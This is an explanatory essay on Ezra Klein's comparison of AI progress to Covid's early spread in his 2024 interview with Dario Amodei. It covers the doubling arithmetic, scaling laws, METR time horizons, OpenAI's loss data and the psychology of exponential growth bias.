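# The comparison of AI progress to Covid's early spread in Ezra Klein's 2024 interview with Dario Amodei

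## What Klein and Amodei said in April 2024

The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024) is a New York Times podcast episode in which the journalist Ezra Klein interviews Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It came out on 12 April, weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3, which many people then considered the strongest AI model available. Klein opened by comparing AI progress to the early spread of Covid, where a number that doubles every few days looks small for weeks and then overwhelms everything. The comparison is Klein's, though a listener could easily remember it as Amodei's because his name is in the episode's title.

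Klein became known as a political blogger in the 2000s, co-founded the news site Vox in 2014 and later moved to the Times, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that has interviewed him. Amodei led the team at OpenAI that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that he and his Anthropic co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020.

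A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant factor in each equal period. It then doubles at a fixed interval, called its doubling time. Money earning compound interest at a fixed rate grows this way, and an infection in a population with no immunity does too for a while.

Amodei bases his expectations for AI on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Klein told his listeners that these are observations, not laws, and that they are based on only a few years of data. He then said that, according to developers, more data and computing power make AI systems more powerful, and that the relationship is predictable and exponential. Klein's introduction moves from prediction error to "power" without explaining that the two are different.

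### Klein's doubling arithmetic

"Human beings have trouble thinking in exponentials," Klein said, and he asked listeners to think back to Covid. If there is one case of coronavirus and cases double every three days, then after t days there have been t/3 doublings and the number of cases is 2^(t/3). Klein gave round figures of a thousand cases on day 30, a million on day 60 and a billion on day 90. The exact values are below, with two more dates near the end.

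| Day | Doublings | Cases | Share of the day-90 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | under 0.0000001% |
| 30 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.0001% |
| 60 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 78 | 26 | 67,108,864 | 6.25% |
| 87 | 29 | 536,870,912 | 50% |
| 90 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 100% |

Two-thirds of the way through the period, the outbreak has reached a thousandth of its final size, even though cases rise by about 26 percent a day from the first week to the last. When Klein said that growth feels normal for a while and then gets out of control, he was describing how it feels to live through the curve, which has no turning point.

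Some of the episode's other language is imprecise, because an exponential curve has no particular steep part. Klein said Amodei believed "we're just hitting the steep part of the curve", and The Ezra Klein Show's notes for the episode described AI's capabilities as shooting up "like a hockey stick". Stretching or shrinking the vertical axis moves the apparent bend, and plotting the same numbers on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor, turns the curve into a straight line.

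The doubling in Klein's illustration also couldn't continue much past day 90, because nine days later the count would be 8.6 billion, more than the number of people on Earth. Klein stopped at a billion, which is reasonable for an explanation of doubling, but a real epidemic runs short of people to infect well before that.

After describing Covid's spread, Klein said that AI developers place the power of their systems "on this kind of curve". The description of Covid was his own, but he was reporting the developers' claim that AI grows exponentially. He gave a doubling time of three days for the virus but none for AI, and he did not say exactly what about AI would be doubling.

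### The column of March 2023

Klein had used Covid to think about AI at least a year earlier. In *This Changes Everything*, a Times column of 12 March 2023, he recalled the weeks when lockdowns were clearly coming but life carried on as usual, and anyone who told their family to stock up on toilet paper "sounded like a loon". He called this "the difficulty of living in exponential time".

The column is about how slowly institutions move, and it contains no doublings or case counts. Governments and societies could not speed up to match the rate at which a virus copies itself, and Klein suspected that having to try caused some of the pandemic's lasting political damage. He thought AI was creating a similar moment. Humanity would have to either adapt faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow the technology down, and he acknowledged that even doing both might not be enough. He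 also acknowledged that developers' progress might stall.

Klein used the Covid comparison to describe a different failure each time. In 2023 he wrote that it "was clear" lockdowns were coming, so people had the information and behaved normally anyway. In 2024 he blamed human intuition, which cannot follow repeated doubling. People who fail to see a wave coming need better arithmetic or a better chart, but those who see it and still go to work as usual need something else, perhaps an employer or a government that will move first.

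*The Difficulty of Living in Exponential Time*, a post on kottke.org, quoted the passage and extended the idea to climate change, which follows some 250 years of carbon emissions. Used that broadly, "exponential" means little more than "too fast for us".

### A smooth process and a spiky public

Klein first asked Amodei about two rhythms: how fast the technology improves, and how fast society notices and reacts. Amodei answered that the underlying process is smooth and, in this case, exponential, but that its spillover into public life "looks very spiky". The spikes come when the technology crosses some critical point or when the public happens to be paying attention.

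Amodei drew his evidence from his own career. OpenAI built GPT-1 in 2018 with about 1/100,000 of the computing power that Anthropic's models used by 2024. That is nearly 17 doublings in about six years, or one roughly every four months, though computing power is an input to AI, not a measure of its ability. Amodei and his colleagues varied the size of models and the amount of data, and found very smooth patterns. They used these to project what would happen if someone spent $100 million or even $10 billion on a model instead of the $10,000 they were spending then, and they expected great economic value.

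After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept training better models through 2021 and 2022, but the public took surprisingly little notice. Amodei began to wonder whether he had been right about the technology but wrong about its practical worth. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, all the excitement he had expected over three years "broke through and came rushing in".

Both Amodei's account and Klein's Covid story have a long calm and then a sudden shock, but the shocks have different causes. In Klein's example, the shock comes from the growth in cases, from a million to a billion in a month. In Amodei's account, the models improved at much the same pace before and after ChatGPT, but attention jumped because a company had put a model in a form that people could talk to.

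The difference matters when the comparison is used as a warning. A health official who knows the doubling time and the share of patients who need a bed can estimate when the hospitals will fill. Amodei claimed similar foresight only about the technology, which he called "eerily" predictable in some ways. He said he couldn't predict society's reaction in the same way, and that guessing which use of AI will catch on is a bit like guessing which musician will top the charts. His own doubts in 2021 and 2022 support this, since he was watching the curve more closely than almost anyone and still could not tell when it would start to matter.

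Amodei suggested that the next jump might come from models with more natural personalities, or from agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as booking a trip or writing and testing a program.

Amodei also dislikes the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that can do whatever a human can, because he sees progress as smooth. He compared AGI to Chicago, which looks like one destination from a distance, but a driver who gets there starts asking about neighbourhoods and streets. He expected no single point on the curve to be decisive, only points at which some group of people would "sit up and take notice". He thought biologists would do so once AI made their field move several times faster.

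Amodei was fairly modest about the evidence for his predictions, which were based on the exponential trend. "My only evidence is that they appear to have been correct" for a few years, he said, and he expected by induction that they would continue to hold. He also described the whole case for alarm as a line on a graph that "weirdos like me believe in".

### Coronavirus as a catastrophe

Covid came up once more, late in the interview, and again Klein raised it. This time growth had nothing to do with it.

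The two were discussing Anthropic's safety policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels according to their dangerous capabilities and sets the safeguards required at each level. Klein doubted that companies would give up control of a hugely profitable technology when their models reached the higher levels. Amodei replied that states had forced industry to do what they wanted in the two world wars, when everyone understood that there was an emergency. Klein did not find the examples comforting and added coronavirus, a catastrophe large enough that companies, governments and ordinary people did things nobody would have expected. He pointed out that all such examples "end up with millions of bodies".

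Amodei replied mainly with a hope that someone would demonstrate the dangers of AI concretely and convincingly before anything bad happened, so that "we learn bloodlessly". He had suggested earlier that if researchers could show that a model really helped people make biological weapons, a coalition for holding back might form around that one danger, whereas a broad warning about exponentials would not persuade a multi-trillion-dollar company or a military general.

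Amodei saw a smaller political role for the exponential than Klein's introduction had suggested. He believed that AI was improving exponentially, which Klein wanted his audience to understand, but he doubted that this would persuade anyone with power to act.

### Whose comparison it is

The wording here comes from *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, a copy of the Times transcript on the blog Neoskeptics, not from the Times's own page or the recording. Despite the word "truncated", the copy runs from Klein's introduction to his sign-off. It labels each speaker and attributes both passages about Covid to Klein. A second blog post supports the copy's general accuracy. *Dario Amodei on "AGI" and the exponential curve* (2024), posted the day after the episode, quotes the AGI exchange from the Times in matching words, though that exchange does not mention Covid.

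The speaker in the doubling passage is almost certainly Klein. The passage comes before he welcomes his guest, and a few sentences later the same speaker refers to Amodei in the third person. Klein's 2023 column shows that he had the idea well before the interview.

Amodei is not known to have compared AI's growth to Covid's, and no known published text credits him with Klein's comparison. His closest remarks in the interview were not about speed. He explained that Anthropic modelled its safety levels on biosafety levels, which classify how dangerous a virus is, and he said that some internet users develop "an immune system" against scams.

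### The comparisons Amodei does use

Amodei does share the idea behind Klein's illustration. In a July 2025 interview, Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, he said that people "aren't very good at making sense of exponentials". If something doubles every six months, he said, then two years before it arrives it looks only one-sixteenth of the way there. His arithmetic is right, since four doublings in two years make a 16-fold increase.

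Klein's epidemic reaches the same fraction, a sixteenth of its day-90 size, on day 78. That leaves the people in his example 12 days, while those in Amodei's have two years, about sixty times as long. Although both curves have the same shape, a government could do a good deal with the extra time.

On that occasion, Amodei compared AI progress to the internet of the 1990s. Computers and network connections kept getting faster, and within a few years it became possible to build a global communications network on top of them, which almost nobody had foreseen. He also cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to more than $4 billion by the middle of 2025. But he put the chance that models would stop improving at some point in the next two years at 20 or 25 percent.

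By 2026 Amodei was returning to the lack of public recognition of AI progress as a theme. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, he said that an exponential seems to go very slowly and then "just zooms past you" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, Fortune). The same month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) borrowed an image from the film *Contact* and described humanity as going through a dangerous adolescence. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that his biggest surprise in three years was how few people recognised what was close at hand.

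In the conversation with Patel, Amodei also changed the picture from 2024 by describing two fast exponentials. One was for what models can do, and the other, which follows from it, was for diffusion, the technology's spread into actual use. Adoption lags because large companies take time to get legal approval and change security permissions, but he expected it to be faster than for any earlier technology. On this view, the economy's response also follows a curve, and the sudden jumps of 2024 look more like jumps in public attention than in use.

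Amodei's closest counterpart to Klein's 2023 column is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026. It compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking, talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He argued that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for AI with the brainpower of millions of Nobel Prize winners. He conceded that earlier caution had been partly reasonable, since nobody knew what form the risks would take.

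That same month, in a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he used the image of a spaceship accelerating to nearly the speed of light. The traveller sleeps and wakes to find that two days have passed on Earth, then three the next night, then four. These numbers grow linearly rather than exponentially, since each night adds one day, but the image is a vivid description of running Anthropic. It also reverses the usual roles, because the person who cannot keep up is aboard the ship, inside the AI company, rather than a member of the public.

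In September, Amodei told CBS News that AI's growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*).

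## Whether AI progress grows the way an epidemic does

An epidemic grows exponentially when each infected person passes the virus on at a steady rate, because new infections then arise in proportion to the number of existing ones. Nobody has to pay for each doubling or decide that it should happen. The growth follows the equation dN/dt = rN, where N is the number of cases and r is the growth rate. The solution is N(t) = N₀e^(rt), and the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. Klein's three-day doubling corresponds to an r of 0.231 per day.

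The same mechanism eventually stops the growth. The standard epidemic model sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered. In that model, the growth rate r is the rate at which a case infects others minus the rate at which cases recover, and the infection rate falls with the share of people still susceptible. If each case infects three others at the start, growth stops once two-thirds of the population is immune, because two of every three people a case would have infected are then immune. Frightened people can stop the growth much earlier by staying at home.

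Total cases therefore follow an S-curve. The simplest version, the logistic curve, adds one factor to the equation: dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where K is the ceiling. When N is 1 percent of K, the outbreak still grows at 99 percent of its original rate, a difference too small to see on a chart. With a three-day doubling time, the outbreak takes another 20 days to reach half the ceiling, where the growth rate has halved.

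### The power law

Scaling laws relate a model's error to what went into training it, not to time. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that word, given the first three. The loss for a test set, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all its tokens.

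Kaplan and his co-authors found that loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.050), where C is computing power, when neither data nor model size held training back. Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the computing power (2^20). The last column below uses the four-month doubling of computing power implied by Amodei's figures for 2018 to 2024.

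| Computing power | Loss remaining | Time needed at a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 96.6% | 4 months |
| 10 times | 89.1% | 13 months |
| 100 times | 79.4% | 27 months |
| 1,000 times | 70.8% | 40 months |
| 100,000 times | 56.2% | 5.5 years |
| 1,048,576 times | 50% | 6.7 years |

The relationship between computing power and a model's loss is a power law with steeply diminishing returns, although Klein told his listeners that the relationship between inputs and a model's power was exponential. It is the inputs that grow exponentially, because companies spend more each year, buy better chips and find better methods. If companies stopped increasing what they put into each new model, the power law would give them no further improvement, whereas a virus can keep spreading without anyone investing in it.

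Better methods can substitute for more chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data made computing power 12.0 times as effective, and better models made it 3.7 times as effective. If the two gains multiply, the combined improvement is 44-fold, or a doubling about every 13 months. The experiment was small by industry standards, and it measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

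Kaplan and his co-authors saw no bend in their trends but noted that loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes an explicit minimum loss in the scaling law and treats the law as a local empirical model because its slope differs between settings.

The power law also describes loss, not ability, so it can't show whether ability grows exponentially. That could happen even while loss falls slowly, because a slightly better predictor might write a program that runs where its predecessor's crashed.

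### Time horizons

The best-known measure of ability that does keep doubling comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and defines each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. METR then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success. For GPT-5, in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure reflects how hard the tasks are for people, and the agent usually works several times faster.

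That month, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's version 1.1, released in January 2026 with more tasks, gave 131 days for the period since 2023, compared with 165 in the first version. At 131 days, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year.

Progress soon outpaced the forecast of a researcher who knew the trend well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress at the current rate. METR had too few long tasks for a more precise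 estimate, and since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR responded with a new set of tests that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published it in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

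ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less robust, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent.

Fithian (2026) raises a more basic problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he estimated how the time a task takes people converts into difficulty for AI, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though each is a tenfold increase. Unlike an extra infection, an extra hour of human working time has no fixed meaning, so a researcher who chose another scale of difficulty could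 draw a differently shaped curve from the same successes and failures.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Naam is criticizing the extrapolation, and METR warns that agents do worse on messy work. Still, his figures are a better guide than the benchmark trend to when AI will do a particular job.

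### The break in OpenAI's loss

Companies rarely publish the loss of their best models, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a common measure for safety limits and released the company's results for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

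Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Because loss is an average of logarithms, this means that the typical probability OpenAI's newest model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and by about 17 percent a year after it. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio from four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

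Steady growth in computing power would not produce such a break, because under the power law it lowers loss by a constant percentage, and so by a smaller amount each year. Something else must have changed. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues for a fairly ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is consistent with *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which points out that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. After so little change, any later improvement would look very steep by comparison.

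Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies used different test data, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's test set was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

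From 2023 to late 2025 OpenAI's loss barely moved, yet METR's time horizons kept doubling every four to seven months, which is hard to reconcile with Klein's version of the scaling hypothesis. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect that stage at all. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

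In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Loss fell much faster, but according to Techkoll, neither METR's capability index nor the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a change in trend at that point. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer written answers, which can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress comes from something other than lower loss. He estimated that the capability of downloadable models at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as that of the best downloadable models, whatever their loss. Unlike an epidemic's early growth, which has a single rate, AI progress has therefore had at least two sources, which have sped up at different times.

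### AI research as the missing feedback

AI could gain the kind of feedback that drives an epidemic if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems. Suppose AI's ability, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = rA^p. If p equals 1, this is the epidemic equation. If p is below 1, perhaps because each improvement is harder to find than the last or because experiments have to wait for chips, growth continues but each doubling takes longer. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so growth speeds up more than it does in an epidemic. Nobody knows p with much confidence.

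The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of this speedup, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

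AI progress could also have sped up without feedback. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately. Each company's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed once. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Since coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's jump, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may also have come from large-scale reasoning training, a year later.

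A finding by Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, supports the training explanation for the earlier jump. Three of Epoch's four measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth did not, possibly because it uses a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training had not focused on such conditions.

A new training method gives one lasting increase in speed, whereas feedback should give further increases, even at companies that have already switched to reasoning models. The public record is still too short to show which is happening. METR found that its staff could use none of the evaluations designed by AI. This suggests that people are still an important part of the feedback loop, since deciding what to test is a large part of research.

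### Whether the trend will continue

Klein raised the simplest doubt in 2024 when he said that scaling laws rest on a few years of observations. Amodei replied that he was relying on induction, since the predictions had been right so far. His evidence is stronger than the number of years suggests, because some of the trends that Kaplan and his co-authors found held across more than seven orders of magnitude. But those trends only describe how loss changes if a company scales up its training. They don't show that the company will manage to do so, and OpenAI apparently didn't for about two years.

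A second doubt is that every exponential in nature eventually levels off into an S-curve. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a version of this argument in *AI scaling myths* (2024). They argued that scaling laws predict loss, but users care about abilities, and no comparable law predicts those. They also expected developers to run short of good training data and saw almost no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

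Part of that argument has held up well. Scaling alone did not produce the gains of the next two years, since much of the improvement came from reasoning training. But overall progress continued, so anyone who took the argument to mean that progress was about to level off would have been wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's findings on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

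The problem with the S-curve objection is that it doesn't predict when progress will reach a limit. METR declines to fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. No one knows the floor for loss either. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki lists this among the open problems with his own metric.

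The same mathematics also means that a distant ceiling doesn't guarantee a long period of exponential growth. Raising the ceiling of a logistic curve tenfold delays the slowdown by only 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at METR's 131-day doubling time. At that rate, two people whose estimates of the ceiling differ by a factor of a thousand would disagree by less than four years about when growth will slow.

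In July 2025, Amodei estimated a 20 to 25 percent chance that progress would stall within two years, which is much less certain than talk of a smooth exponential suggests. By December 2026, with about seven months of that period left, progress had not stalled. Time horizons had lengthened from about two hours to well beyond what METR's older tasks could measure, and OpenAI's loss was falling faster than before.

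Continued progress is only weak evidence for Amodei's judgment. He gave it a 75 to 80 percent chance, and a sceptic who thought progress was as likely to stall as to continue would have given it 50 percent. If progress lasts until July 2027, the result will favour Amodei's forecast over the sceptic's by odds of about three to two.

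## Whether people fail to see it, and the dispute over February 2020

Klein's second premise was that people have trouble thinking in exponentials. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, and the evidence supports it well as a claim about mental arithmetic. They call the tendency to underestimate exponential growth "exponential growth bias". *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of this research, uses the economists Stango and Zinman's definition, "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Linearizing means expecting each period to add the same amount as the last, when each adds more.

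### Fifty years of bad guesses

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment in 1975. They showed people a short series, such as a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked them to guess a later value by intuition. Five years after the last value shown, the index would be about 22,000. Often two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct answer.

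Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe the pattern of errors with a simple model. If the true series is y = e^(bx), each step multiplies it by e^b. People continued the series as if each step multiplied it by αe^(βb), where α was 1 or slightly more and β was typically below 0.2. In the pollution example b is 1, so the index really grows 2.72-fold a year. Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 expects it to grow 1.22-fold a year and to reach about 400 after five years.

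Giving people a longer run of data did not help, as the title of the 1978 paper states. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people misjudged a series much less when it was inverted so that it fell instead of rising, though even then only about a quarter of them got the numerical versions right.

Covid let researchers repeat the test with a quantity that people cared about. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of American participants, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth over the period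 by 45.7 percent. They knew roughly how big the outbreak was, but their guesses rose in a nearly straight line. This pattern was stronger among conservatives than among liberals.

The other two studies tested ways to correct the mistake. In one, a three-sentence reminder that cases were doubling every three days made people's guesses more accurate and raised their support for social distancing. In the last study, everyone learned the current count and the doubling time, then estimated the count 15 days ahead. Half of them first estimated it at three-day intervals. Their final estimates were 173 percent higher than the other half's, and they were more willing to support a lockdown. This is encouraging for Klein's method, since he walked his listeners through the doublings in much the same way.

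Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, ran another pandemic experiment that came even closer to Klein's example. They asked people how large an outbreak of 974 cases would become in 30 days, telling some the daily growth rate and others the doubling time.

| What participants learned | Share showing the bias | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
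| Doubles every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| Grows 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Doubles every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |

The last two rows describe almost the same outbreak, growing at the rate Klein used. People who saw the growth described in doublings came 17 times closer to the right answer, but their median answer was still only a quarter of it. Participants did even worse when estimating how many cases a slowdown would prevent. Stretching the doubling time from three days to eight prevents about 984,000 cases, but the median answer was 82,000.

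Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In an earlier paper, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele report that most participants expected others to underestimate the growth, and then underestimated it themselves.

### What this says about judging AI

On the Big Technology Podcast, Amodei gave an example with only four doublings, in which growth looks one-sixteenth complete two years before the end. "You can really get fooled by it," he said of exponential growth.

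The experiments suggest that people would estimate the growth in this example fairly well if they were told the doubling time. The slower outbreak in Schonger and Sele's study went through almost as many doublings, 3.75, and the median person who knew its doubling time guessed slightly too high. The huge errors came with ten doublings. Without a doubling time, people would probably do much worse. Someone who continued the raw series with a β of 0.2 would expect it to grow only 1.7-fold in those two years.

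The harder problem is that AI has no equivalent of the daily case count. Governments published that count, and every entry in it was a case of the same disease. AI progress can be measured by time horizons, loss or revenue, which change at different rates. Amodei then applied his point to Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year. Revenue growing at that rate doubles every 3.6 months, so in two years it grows 100-fold, compared with 16-fold if it doubled every six months.

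Someone who doubts that AI will transform their job may never have seen a chart of METR's time horizons, or may have seen one and concluded that it doesn't measure their job. Explaining exponential growth would help neither person, because the first lacks information and the second disagrees about what the information means.

Nobody can know that AI is "one-sixteenth of the way there" until its growth is over. A technology about to grow 16-fold can look identical today to one about to stall, and Amodei himself allowed for a stall. The psychologists, by contrast, could mark their participants' answers as wrong because they already knew the true answer.

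This weakens Amodei's later complaints about public recognition but doesn't refute them. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that it was "absolutely wild" to hear people, including people in the AI world, still talking about the same old political issues so near the end of the exponential, by which he meant the arrival of the "country of geniuses". He thought that was 90 percent likely within ten years and expected it much sooner. Patel replied that nobody still disputes that AGI will arrive this century, and that the disagreement is over whether it is one year away or ten. People who understand exponential growth can still disagree about that timing.

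Amodei's June 2026 essay describes something closer to the bias in the experiments. He writes that AI seemed a mundane technology, comparable to a new consumer app or cryptocurrency, to people who looked only at what it could do at the time. These people ignored how fast AI was improving. Lammers and colleagues make the same criticism of President Trump's early remarks on Covid, which focused on how few Americans were infected. But Amodei also thought attitudes to AI were changing. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how dangerous AI could be in the hands of hackers, he considered the evidence undeniable and found policymakers more willing to act, though he now complained that their actions were at least a year behind.

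Some people fail to see the growth simply because their information is old. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid* (2026), notes that many people outside the technology industry still judge AI by pictures of six-fingered hands and the facts that earlier chatbots made up. They would learn more from using a current model for an hour than from looking at a chart.

Some people see it and say nothing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson already understood exponential growth in February 2020. A friend wrote to him about the virus on 4 February, and by late March both of her parents had it. In *On “armchair epidemiology”* (2020), Aaronson apologised to her for having been too afraid of ridicule to warn his friends properly. His failure is closer to the one in Klein's 2023 column, where people had the facts and carried on as normal, than to the one in Klein's 2024 introduction.

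### Schrittwieser and Shumer

Others have since made the comparison at greater length, including Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, published in September 2025. Commentators were then debating whether AI was a bubble, which reminded him of the first weeks of the pandemic, when politicians and journalists kept treating a global outbreak as a remote possibility long after the trend had made it obvious. He thought people were noticing that AI still made mistakes on some tasks and concluding that it would never do them well, although a few years earlier it could not do them at all.

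Schrittwieser cited METR's time horizons and GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare AI's work with that of people in their field. The best model had come close to matching the humans. He extrapolated that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and that at least one would match experts in many industries by the end of that year. METR's rough estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 passed the first mark several months early.

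Matt Shumer's essay *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), which reached far more people, opens with the words "Think back to February 2020". The stock market was doing well, children were in school, and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too much time on strange parts of the internet. About three weeks later, offices had closed and everyone's life had changed. Shumer thought AI was in the same "this seems overblown" phase, as om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026) recounts. He thought coding had changed first and other professions would follow.

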